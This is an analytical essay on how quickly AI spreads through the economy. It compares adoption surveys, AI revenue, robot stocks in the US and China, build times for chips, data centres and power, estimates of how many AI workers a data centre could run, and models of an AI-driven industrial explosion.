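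Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between offering a capability to people and people using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day, according to a later essay in AI as Normal Technology. In August 2025, GPT-5 introduced a switch that chose the model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. The essay treats this as a success for patient product design. It is also evidence against the essay's position, because OpenAI removed the obstacle with a software update and hundreds of millions of people did not have to learn anything.

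The core of the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a sufficiently capable AI system could redesign the office, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker". Companies already give new employees an account, a manual, a supervisor and some weeks to settle in. A system that could do a whole job would use the same arrangements, so the firm would not have to break the job into parts that suit a machine. The system could also read the old databases, write the software that connects them and train its human colleagues. Aschenbrenner expected firms to adopt weaker models slowly because of the integration work, and adoption to jump when a model arrived that needed little of it.

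Firms that refuse to change might not slow the spread of AI much either. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start, as the builders of new plants did in the 1920s with unit drive (a separate electric motor for each machine), and take customers from older firms.

Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of drop-in replacements, because firms would still need to evaluate such systems carefully before trusting them. Unlike a new employee, an AI system has no references or licence that a court or professional body can take away, and it cannot go to prison for fraud. Any flaw would also be repeated in every copy a firm installed. The drop-in argument is therefore convincing for process redesign, technical integration and training, which a capable system could do itself. It is much less convincing for liability and regulation, which depend on other people's consent. *ai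 is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption will be slow in safety-critical fields but still rejects the comparison with ordinary technology, because AI may change human life more than any earlier invention. AI could have that effect without being adopted any faster.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan debates Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who takes rapid change more seriously. Cotra suggests watching how well AI applies what it has learned in one setting to another. If a system trained on public material can do useful work in its first week at an unfamiliar company, firms need much less preparation than the history of electricity suggests. Narayanan is closer to the truth if every deployment needs months of practice on the company's own cases. He and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve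 itself.

### What the surveys count

Surveys of AI use from late 2025 produced figures from 7 to 71 percent, mainly because surveyors asked different people about different amounts of use. The Census Bureau counts firms, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights each firm by its number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares firms' answers with individuals' reports of their own use at work. The European Central Bank let firms say how much they used AI.

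| Who counts as a user | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US individuals who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| European firms that use AI at all, even infrequently | Late 2025 | 71% |
| European firms that use AI significantly | Late 2025 | 7% |

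The first figure is low partly because it counts every firm equally, whatever its size. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts Census data up to August 2026, which show that roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest use AI. Individuals report more use than firms do, probably in part because employees use chatbots on their own and the person who fills in the company's form doesn't count that as company use. The European figure includes firms that use AI only occasionally, so it doesn't show that Europe is far ahead of the United States.

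The Census Bureau also changed its question in November 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that the old question asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", which left out firms that used AI only for marketing or accounts. A chart that joins the old and new series therefore shows a jump that did not happen. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, according to Allen.

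Firms have predicted their own adoption quite well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. In the winter of 2025–26, 22 percent expected to be using it within six months, and actual use reached that level by July. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using AI six months ahead, so firms were planning for steady growth rather than a leap.

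If the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will reach half in early 2031. If adoption instead follows the S-shaped curve common to many technologies, it will reach half around the end of 2029. Either would be much faster than the adoption of electricity, but the difference is partly due to how adoption is measured. David measured the share of all factory power that came from electric motors, whereas the Census Bureau counts a firm as a user even if one employee used AI to draft one letter. Comin and colleagues found that the S-curve no longer fits when adoption is measured by how much each adopter uses a technology.

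McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, comes closer to measuring depth. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The flat figure is only weak evidence that agents don't raise profits, because companies that began using them in the past year may still be at the bottom of the J-curve.

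Software development is a better test of the two positions because programmers work entirely on computers, took up AI early and seldom need a regulator's approval. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan published in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. The gap between coding and releases would arise if writing code made up about 36 percent of the work behind a release and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast. The work per release would then fall by 23 percent, allowing 30 percent more releases. On the same assumptions, even instant coding would allow only 56 percent more releases, because someone would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it.

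This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but only for tools that speed up one part of a job. It doesn't refute the reply, which is about systems that would do the other 64 percent too. The missing downloads are harder to reconcile with the reply, because even a system that did all the developers' work would not give users more time to try new software.

### How revenue can grow so much faster than use

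AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the number of firms using AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. In August 2026, *The Business Times* reported that it was more than $40 billion, and Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion.

Revenue depends on both the number of customers and how much each one spends. If the number of paying firms rises by a fifth and each spends three times as much, revenue rises to 3.6 times its previous level. A bank that moves from chatbots to agents working all day can multiply its bill without changing the Census figure. Revenue also includes sales to consumers and to buyers outside the United States. It measures what customers pay for AI rather than what they gain from it, so a company experimenting with agents to no effect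 adds as much to revenue as one that spends the same amount and doubles its output.

The two companies' combined sales of about $105 billion equal about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so they can grow very quickly while AI still plays a small part in the economy.

User numbers can also overstate how far AI has spread through workplaces, because people can try a free product that everyone is talking about without yet changing how they work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it then took about another year to reach 200 million.

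### Warehouses, trucks, ports and factories

Businesses that make or move physical things use AI less than offices do. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* breaks down national Census figures by industry. Information, professional services, education and finance are well ahead, manufacturing is in the lower half, and transportation and construction lag. Wholesale trade is also below the national average, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Census* (2026). AI can't do most of the work in a warehouse without machines, so warehouses face build-out lag as well as adoption lag.

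Deploying robots at scale can take many years, even for a rich and determined buyer. Amazon bought the warehouse-robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and announced its millionth robot thirteen years later, in July 2025. At the same time, it introduced an AI model to direct the robots' movements, which it expected to cut their travel time by 10 percent. Once a company has the machines, it can improve them all with a software update, so a firm or country that already has many robots could use better AI much sooner than one that has to buy them first.

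Driverless freight is at an earlier stage. In May 2025 the American company Aurora began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston in a truck with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, although Aurora said its system did not need one. The United States has about two million drivers of heavy trucks, so replacing even a tenth of them would take a fleet thousands of times larger than Aurora's at its launch. In China, manufacturers have put thousands of small, slow driverless delivery vans on city streets, where a mistake does less harm than it would with a 36-tonne truck on a motorway.

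The obstacle to automation at US ports is mainly political. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and their contract keeps a ban on fully automated terminals until 2030. China has about fifty automated terminals and the United States only a handful. Better AI would do little to narrow that gap while the contract lasts.

The gap between China and the United States is widest in factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world's total, while American factories installed 34,200. China had just over two million in operation. Most of these robots repeat programmed movements and use little or no AI, so the figures indicate how much machinery AI could eventually control, not how much it controls now.

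China's lead in industrial robots is less clear per worker. The International Federation of Robotics reported 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in China in 2023 and 295 in the United States, but its Chinese figure implies a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million. Chinese censuses have counted around 100 million, which would put China at about 175 robots per 10,000 employees, behind the United States.

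### Which country is furthest ahead in use?

The United States has the leading AI models but is not the heaviest user. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 percent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1 percent in the first half. The United States ranked 24th, while the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes those two countries' high rankings to fast internet, government support and digital skills training, none of which requires a domestic AI laboratory.

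AI use in China is hard to measure from outside because few Chinese users rely on American products. China's official internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. The count is based on self-reported survey responses and includes casual use, so it is not comparable with Microsoft's estimates or with the 41 percent of Americans who reported using AI for work.

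Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2025 that Chinese businesses were well behind American ones in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. They regarded these as the real source of American advantage, much as Ding does. They thought a lead of 6 to 12 months in models mattered far less. A company that keeps its records on paper or on a back-office computer has little for an AI system to connect to. Historical evidence supports their emphasis on such foundations, since Comin and colleagues found that countries that lead in using one technology tend to lead in others.

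The evidence therefore favours the United States in office work and China in the number of robots, though it is unclear which country leads in robots per factory worker. American firms can put a better model to use more quickly in work that consists of text, code and records. China would have the advantage if AI became good at directing robots, because it already has more of them and installs more than eight times as many each year as the United States. China could also catch up in offices faster than the United States could in factories, since moving a company's records to the cloud takes less time than building and equipping a plant.

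## How long do chips, data centres and power take to build?

A developer can release a new AI model in a day, but the machines that run it take years to build. In the United States in 2026, a large data centre needs about two years from announcement to its first working chips. A new chip factory takes two to four years, and a new power station more than five. Companies can do much of this work in parallel, so the build-out lag is closer to the longest of these times than to their sum.

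### From chip factory to working data centre

Most of the times below come from two sources. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines chip supply. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates how long data centres take to build in ten countries.

| What has to be built or delivered | Time in 2026 |
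|---|---|
| Chip fabrication plant | 2 to 4 years, sometimes longer |
| US data centre with its own generators | 18 months |
| US data centre on the public grid | 30 months |
| Large transformer, North America | more than 2 years, up to 5 |
| Large gas turbine | 2 to 5 years |
| US power station, from grid application to operation | about 5½ years |

An AI chip combines processors cut from a silicon wafer with stacks of fast memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. It cannot quickly make more, because chips must be made in clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin one. TSMC has run the production line for the best AI chips near or above its planned capacity since late 2025, partly by putting off maintenance. Customers have also reserved the entire output of a fourth plant in Arizona, where construction has not started.

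The delay is longer than construction time alone, because manufacturers do not start building until they believe the demand is real. ChatGPT set off a rush for AI chips at the end of 2022, yet TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and in 2024 than they had in 2022. They were cautious because they had recently expanded for customers who turned out to have ordered the same chips twice during the pandemic. CNAS attributes much of the present shortage to that caution.

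Memory may stay in short supply the longest. Only three large producers remain (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron), and the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Making more of it leaves less for phones and laptops, and the price of some ordinary memory rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030, but he gains when worried customers sign long contracts, so 2030 is better read as a late estimate than as a central one.

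Packaging, the step that joins processors and memory, was the main bottleneck in 2023. It has since eased, but in 2026 analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's chip production from four million to three million because of packaging problems.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a data centre takes to go from its announcement, or the start of construction, to its first working chips: 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (not counting any delay from the war with Iran), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They exclude the earlier search for land and permits, and they assume a 100-megawatt site takes another year to be fully running.

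The wait for electricity explains most of the difference between fast and slow data centre projects, and putting up the building is seldom the slow part. An American site with its own generators opens a year earlier than one that waits for the grid. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks construction by satellite, allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation for the interior work, racks and network.

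New power stations also have to wait to connect to the grid. In 2024 a typical large American project waited 30 months for permission to connect and another 35 to begin operating. The second wait was 11 months in 2007. Texas connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. It lets a power station connect before every line has been upgraded, then orders it to produce less when the lines are full. The queue for electricity also overstates demand. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that data-centre developers drop two-thirds of their requests for power once they have to pay to make them.

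Generators on site avoid the grid, but so many companies want them that there is now a queue for turbines too. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had 116 gigawatts under contract in July 2026, according to Turbomachinery International (2026), and expected to build 20 gigawatts a year at first, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. At that pace it would finish shipping the 116 gigawatts around the start of 2031, the year Jaffe (2026) gives for new deliveries. More than half of the 116 gigawatts is reserved places rather than firm orders, so the queue would shorten if some data-centre builders dropped out.

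Other makers are in a similar position. Mitsubishi Power's regional head cited five-year delivery times in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Siemens Energy executives have given less consistent dates. A sales executive said in April that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026), while another executive told S&P Global that it was booked out only until its 2028 financial year, with slots in the following two years filling quickly.

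### How xAI built in months

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has built much faster than the table suggests is possible. In 2024 it installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai. The site, Colossus 1, was a former Electrolux appliance factory, so the company already had a building. It used mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat the project as unrepresentative.

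xAI repeated the method on a larger scale at Colossus 2. It bought a Memphis warehouse in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts running six months later, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. Because Memphis objected to more turbines, xAI put them across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former Duke Energy power station. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that Mississippi let the company run them for up to 12 months without a permit. In May 2026 the site still took no power from the local utility, and Cleanview counted about 59 turbines with a total capacity of 1.3 gigawatts. By July, state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. Building this quickly has placed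 a burden on Southaven's residents, and disputes over permits and pollution continue.

Even this project took longer than Musk claimed. He said in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk’s xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI's satellite images showed cooling for only 350 megawatts. Epoch's *Colossus 2* put the computing equipment at 946 megawatts in August, 17 months after xAI bought the warehouse.

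xAI saved time by starting with an empty building, an old power-station site, small turbines that were easier to get than large ones and a regulator willing to wait for the paperwork. It also bought chips that somebody else's factories could already make. None of this made a chip plant or a transmission line any quicker to build. A country that tried to build everything this way would soon run out of spare turbines and patient neighbours.

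### Do RAND's ranges hold up?

In his model of economic competition, Sytsma assumes that a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5. He took these ranges from a news article, a 2022 Micron press release and a law firm's web page. He uses them to set how fast a follower makes up a shortage of hardware. The resulting rates imply that the shortage would halve in two to seven years if nothing else affected it.

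His range for chip plants agrees fairly well with CNAS's figure of two to four years or more, though its low end is half a year higher. Location explains part of the spread, since according to one of his sources, a plant takes twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan.

Sytsma's upper limit for data centres looks too high for large AI projects. *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, 2026) gives Epoch's range as just over a year to about 3.6 years, and the national estimates of Phillips-Robins and colleagues run from 1.8 to 3.5 years. A figure above five years is realistic only if the count starts at an earlier stage, such as the land purchase. The American company Colt, for example, took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt site. Colossus 1 took four months, far below Sytsma's minimum. For a well-funded developer that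 already has land, one to three and a half years would be a better range in 2026. A follower that could buy chips freely would then catch up in data centres sooner than in Sytsma's slowest cases.

### Money, power or chips?

Five American companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, their combined investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would force them to borrow more or spend their reserves. After studying Anthropic's plans, Epoch still judged that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the next thing to stop growth.

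Companies spend this freely because delays are so expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay reduces the value of a 100-megawatt American data centre by about $550 million, while doubling electricity prices would reduce it by $441 million. A developer will therefore pay more for power from its own turbines if it arrives sooner. The estimate depends on uncertain forecasts of what customers will pay for computing, and delay would cost much less if demand fell.

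CNAS reports that electricity was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 and that chips took its place in 2026. Even an older chip, the H100 from 2023, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years before. A shortage of electricity can lead to a shortage of chips two or three years later, because companies that expect to be short of power order fewer chips, which gives their suppliers less reason to build factories.

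Local opposition has been a smaller obstacle so far. In *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers*, Quaglione (2026) estimates that it led to the cancellation of at least $85 billion of American projects over three years, about an eighth of what the five companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. In July, New York adopted the first state moratorium on new data centres. A ban in one state mainly sends projects elsewhere, but under a federal ban they could not move to another state.

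### American chips and Chinese electricity

China generated about a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that it has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Unfortunately for China, it makes very few. They put its output of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of the American level in 2025 and at 1 to 2 percent in 2026. (American output here includes chips that American companies design and TSMC makes in Taiwan.)

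Analysts compare different chips in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. The figures for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| | Colossus 2, United States | Horinger, China |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 946 MW | 170 MW |
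| Cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 1,175 | 476 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $32,000 | $79,000 |

Huawei's site uses about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing power, and its cost is higher by about the same ratio. China can supply the extra electricity, but the extra cost is harder to cover, and more spending would not remove the limits on Huawei's chip production.

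The gap in computing power is likely to narrow slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying these ratios gives a total gap of about 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese chips also come with less reliable software, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

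American export controls often prevent Chinese buyers from getting advanced AI chips. Buying the chips would take months, but building a domestic industry to make them takes years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so three million of them would equal 37 sites the size of Horinger.

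The United States is short of electricity and transmission capacity. It built an average of 2,000 miles of new transmission line a year from 2012 to 2016, but only 700 a year over the next five years. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. At its current rate, GE Vernova would take two and a half years to build 50 gigawatts of turbines.

The United States has more ways around its power shortage than China has around its chip shortage. The International Energy Agency calculates that existing grids in the United States and the European Union could supply about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if data centres could cut their demand for 1 percent of the time. Americans can also build them abroad. China has no comparable workaround for making advanced chips, so its shortage looks more serious for the next two or three years.

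A contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States in computing power after 2030, because limits on American electricity supply will tighten and China may by then have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the finest chip patterns. So far only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. If China fails to build its own, its electricity supply will help it much less.

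### Why the chips already installed matter most at first

If a developer finished a model tomorrow that could do an office worker's whole job, a data centre it began the same day would open in about two years. Until then, the number of copies the developer could run would depend on chips already installed or on order. It could usually switch those chips to the new model just by loading it.

The developer could expand fastest by taking over chips that others are using. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used a little over a tenth of them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. A company in that position could have grown several times over by outbidding other users, without waiting for construction. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic did something similar in May 2026, when it agreed to use Colossus 1 and expected to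 have more than 300 megawatts within the month. Such deals don't increase the world's total number of chips.

### How many AI workers could one data centre run?

A rough estimate needs four numbers:

workers at once = (chips × operations per chip per second) ÷ (operations per word × words per worker per second)

Colossus 2 supplies the first, with 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can in principle perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but a chip writing text spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so assume that it achieves 5 percent of this, or 100 trillion. (This is also why fast memory is so valuable.)

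A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At 1.25 tokens per word, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 250 billion operations per word. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which puts human thinking at 10 words a second.

Each chip then produces 400 words a second, enough for 40 AI workers, and the whole site could run about 44 million at once. Each could work around the clock, matching the weekly hours of four full-time employees. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

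| Changed assumption | Workers at once |
|---|---|
| None | 44 million |
| Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents instead of Colossus 2's | 3.2 million |
| Chips achieve 15 percent of peak speed instead of 5 | 133 million |
| The model is ten times as large, so each word costs ten times as much | 4.4 million |
| Each worker needs ten times as many words, for drafts, checks and failed attempts | 4.4 million |
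| Only 6 percent of the chips run workers, and the rest do research, training and other jobs | 2.7 million |

If the last three changes all apply, the site runs only 27,000 workers. The 6 percent comes from AI 2027, which forecasts that a leading company will use most of its computing power for experiments, training data, training runs and customers.

Market prices provide a check on the first estimate. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed estimates from developers' prices that an H100 does one hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, Colossus 2 would do the work of 2.2 million experts, a twentieth of the first estimate. The lower number is probably more accurate for demanding work, because customers also pay for the model to read documents and think at length, while the first estimate counts only a normal human flow of words. Prices also include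 the developer's profit, so the real number could be somewhat higher.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) compares the text that OpenAI's models process in a day with what a person reads, thinks and writes. It concludes that the company had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. caseymilkweed puts the number of human knowledge workers at roughly a billion. Even if the largest data centre in the world could run 44 million digital workers, it could replace only a few percent of those people at any one moment.

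### How long would ten times as many take?

If recent trends continue, a tenfold increase in the computing power of the largest single data centre will take two to three years. Epoch finds that this computing power has doubled every 7 months since August 2024. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at that rate. The record for electrical power at a single data centre has doubled more slowly, every 10 months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. If chips stopped improving and computing power grew only as fast as electrical power, the tenfold increase would take 33 months.

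Each of these records is for a single site, and a company can break one by gathering chips that would otherwise have gone to several sites. Worldwide production is a better guide to the total. CNAS reports that it was growing more than threefold a year. If annual output triples each year, it rises tenfold in about 25 months. If it only doubles, that takes 40 months.

Growth could also stop being exponential. If the world started with 20 million H100-equivalents and factories added 20 million every year, the stock would take nine years to reach 200 million. Whether tenfold growth takes two years or nine therefore depends mostly on how many new chip plants companies have already started, because each plant takes two to four years to build.

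Ten sites like Colossus 2, at its present cost and efficiency, would cost $358 billion, about half of what the five largest American builders planned to invest in 2026. They would need 9.5 gigawatts, or half a year of GE Vernova's turbine production. A single project on this scale is feasible, but it would be much harder if every competitor tried to build one at once, because they would all be bidding for the same wafers and transformers.

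Better software could make part of this construction unnecessary. If researchers cut the computing needed per word to a tenth, the chips already installed could run ten times as many AI workers. AI 2027 relies on such gains for its forecast that a leading company could run a million very fast copies by the end of 2027. A follower that learned the same method would gain by the same factor, so hardware would still determine the ratio of the leader's workers to the follower's.

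### What scarcity does to each side

Scarce hardware slows the leader's use of its own AI. If Colossus 2 can run two million capable AI workers and companies want fifty million, the developer will sell the capacity to whoever pays most, and many firms ready to reorganise will have to wait. The leader must also choose between serving customers today and training the next model, because both use the same chips. Anthropic, for instance, has limited how much customers can use its models at busy hours.

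A follower that cannot obtain chips faces a bigger problem, even if it steals the leader's model on the day of release. Epoch expects Horinger to have only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, whereas Colossus 2 should have 1,824,000 a year earlier. Under the first estimate's assumptions, a follower with Horinger's chips could run 3.2 million workers, while a leader with Colossus 2 could run 44 million. Sytsma calls hardware a possible "moat" because the leader can spend its extra income on still more chips.

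The leader has some control over this advantage, because it can decide whether to sell chips to the follower. While chips are scarce, each sale also reduces the leader's own supply, since an H200 takes up factory capacity that could have produced a newer chip for an American customer. In March 2026, when uncertainty over the rules held up H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved some of its capacity at TSMC to its next generation of chips, which OpenAI and Google had already ordered.

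## Could AI speed up its own deployment by running industry?

Today's construction times are based on people doing the building. A sufficiently capable AI might shorten them, first by directing human workers and later by controlling robots that make more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, uses "industrial explosion" to mean the rapid growth in physical production that would follow. It divides this process into AI-directed human labour, robot factories that copy themselves, and manufacturing with very small machines.

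### A tenfold gain without new robots

In the first stage people still do the physical work, and AI tells them how. A worker could wear a camera and microphone so that an AI system can follow each movement and suggest a better one. The same system could reorganise the factory and coordinate many people on a complicated project. None of this requires new robots, so it could begin soon after AI masters office work. Forethought estimates the gain in output by multiplying three factors:

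2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The first factor comes from studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. The second is the gap between top firms and average ones. The third comes from assuming that office workers who lose their jobs to AI take up manual work.

The factor of three looks too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, examined a similar gap in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026). He finds that a plant near the top of its industry makes about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and that AI could plausibly close only a third of such gaps. On those figures, better management would raise output by about 15 percent, and the product of the three factors would fall to between four and five.

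Some equipment also can't produce much more, however well people run it. A blast furnace that already runs day and night will not make ten times as much steel if its operators get better advice. The gain from better advice, whatever its size, happens only once, and growth slows when everybody works about as well as a person can.

### Factories that copy themselves

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A group of factories, some making motors and others making the machine tools that make motors, would eventually produce every machine in the group, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Output would then no longer depend on the number of people.

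Forethought estimates in two ways how long such a group would take to double. The first compares what factories cost with what they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of capital to add $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about two years, the time they would take to add as much value as the capital they use. (The note gives both figures in billions and inverts the fraction, but its answer is right.) Forethought thinks AI management could shorten this time by a factor of two to four, and estimates a year or less.

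The second method, to which Forethought gives less weight, calculates how soon a robot would pay for itself. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and does the job of a worker who earns $40,000 a year. If it works three times the hours and twice as productively as the average worker, it does $240,000 worth of work a year and covers its cost in five months. But that price applies only if the robot factory already exists. Forethought raises the payback time to between one and two years to allow for new factories, then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

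Both methods therefore give an estimate of about a year, but the note's final estimate is more cautious, with the first doublings taking "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades". The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in about two years when demand was strong.

If a stock of one million robots doubled every year, it would reach one billion in ten years, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Most would arrive near the end. After five years there would be only 32 million, about one for every 250 people.

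Forethought expects the pace to quicken, since manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. When the cost of a robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Evidence from other industries suggests that halving the cost takes between one and five doublings of output, with three as the average for the whole economy. If it takes three, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the billionth robot arrives after about five and a half years. If it takes five, the billionth robot arrives after seven and a half years. The only figure specific to robots comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that does not publish the data behind the figure.

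The third stage relies on small things being quicker to build. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought takes days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines that could rebuild a modern economy. Nobody has built such machines, so the animals show only that physics allows something with a brain to copy itself quickly.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how fast industry could grow without assuming nanotechnology. Binder designs a solar power system to last one year instead of twenty-five, which saves most of the material, and calculates that it could double every ten days to a month. He adds that robots and chips have much longer supply chains and might grow more slowly.

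### Why machines would lag behind minds

Forethought expects an industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, and to be slower at first. Office work produces documents and recordings that AI can learn from, but data about physical work is expensive to collect. AI algorithms also double in efficiency in a year or less, while robots take one to four years.

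The feedback is also slower. A developer can load a new model onto every chip it has, but a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build the first few million robots. For some time after AGI, the leader's AI could direct far more machinery than the leader had, and a follower that copied the model in that period would not be far behind in construction.

### What an input-output table adds

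In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates the doubling time from government statistics on what each industry buys from every other. An input-output table arranges these purchases in a grid, where one column shows how much aluminium, electricity and machining go into a dollar's worth of aircraft, and another shows how much ore and electricity go into the aluminium. Economists can follow the columns back to find everything an aircraft requires. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

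To see how such a table yields a growth rate, suppose an economy has 1,000 machines. In a year, one machine can make two tonnes of steel or turn two tonnes of steel into two new machines. If 500 machines make 1,000 tonnes of steel and the other 500 turn it into 1,000 new machines, the number of machines doubles in a year. Any other split leaves either steel or machines unused.

If each machine needs an operator and the country has only 1,000 operators, any machines beyond the first 1,000 will stand idle, so nobody has a reason to build them. Binder thinks this is why rich countries consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If robots can operate the machines, the owners can reinvest nearly everything.

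Binder's real table covers about 400 American industries in 2017, with figures for the buildings and equipment each holds. John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth such an economy can sustain. The next table gives the results of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* as Binder adds each complication.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing, plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 14 months |
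| Industry has to build the robots and chips that replace workers | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Plants run as hard as in a national emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
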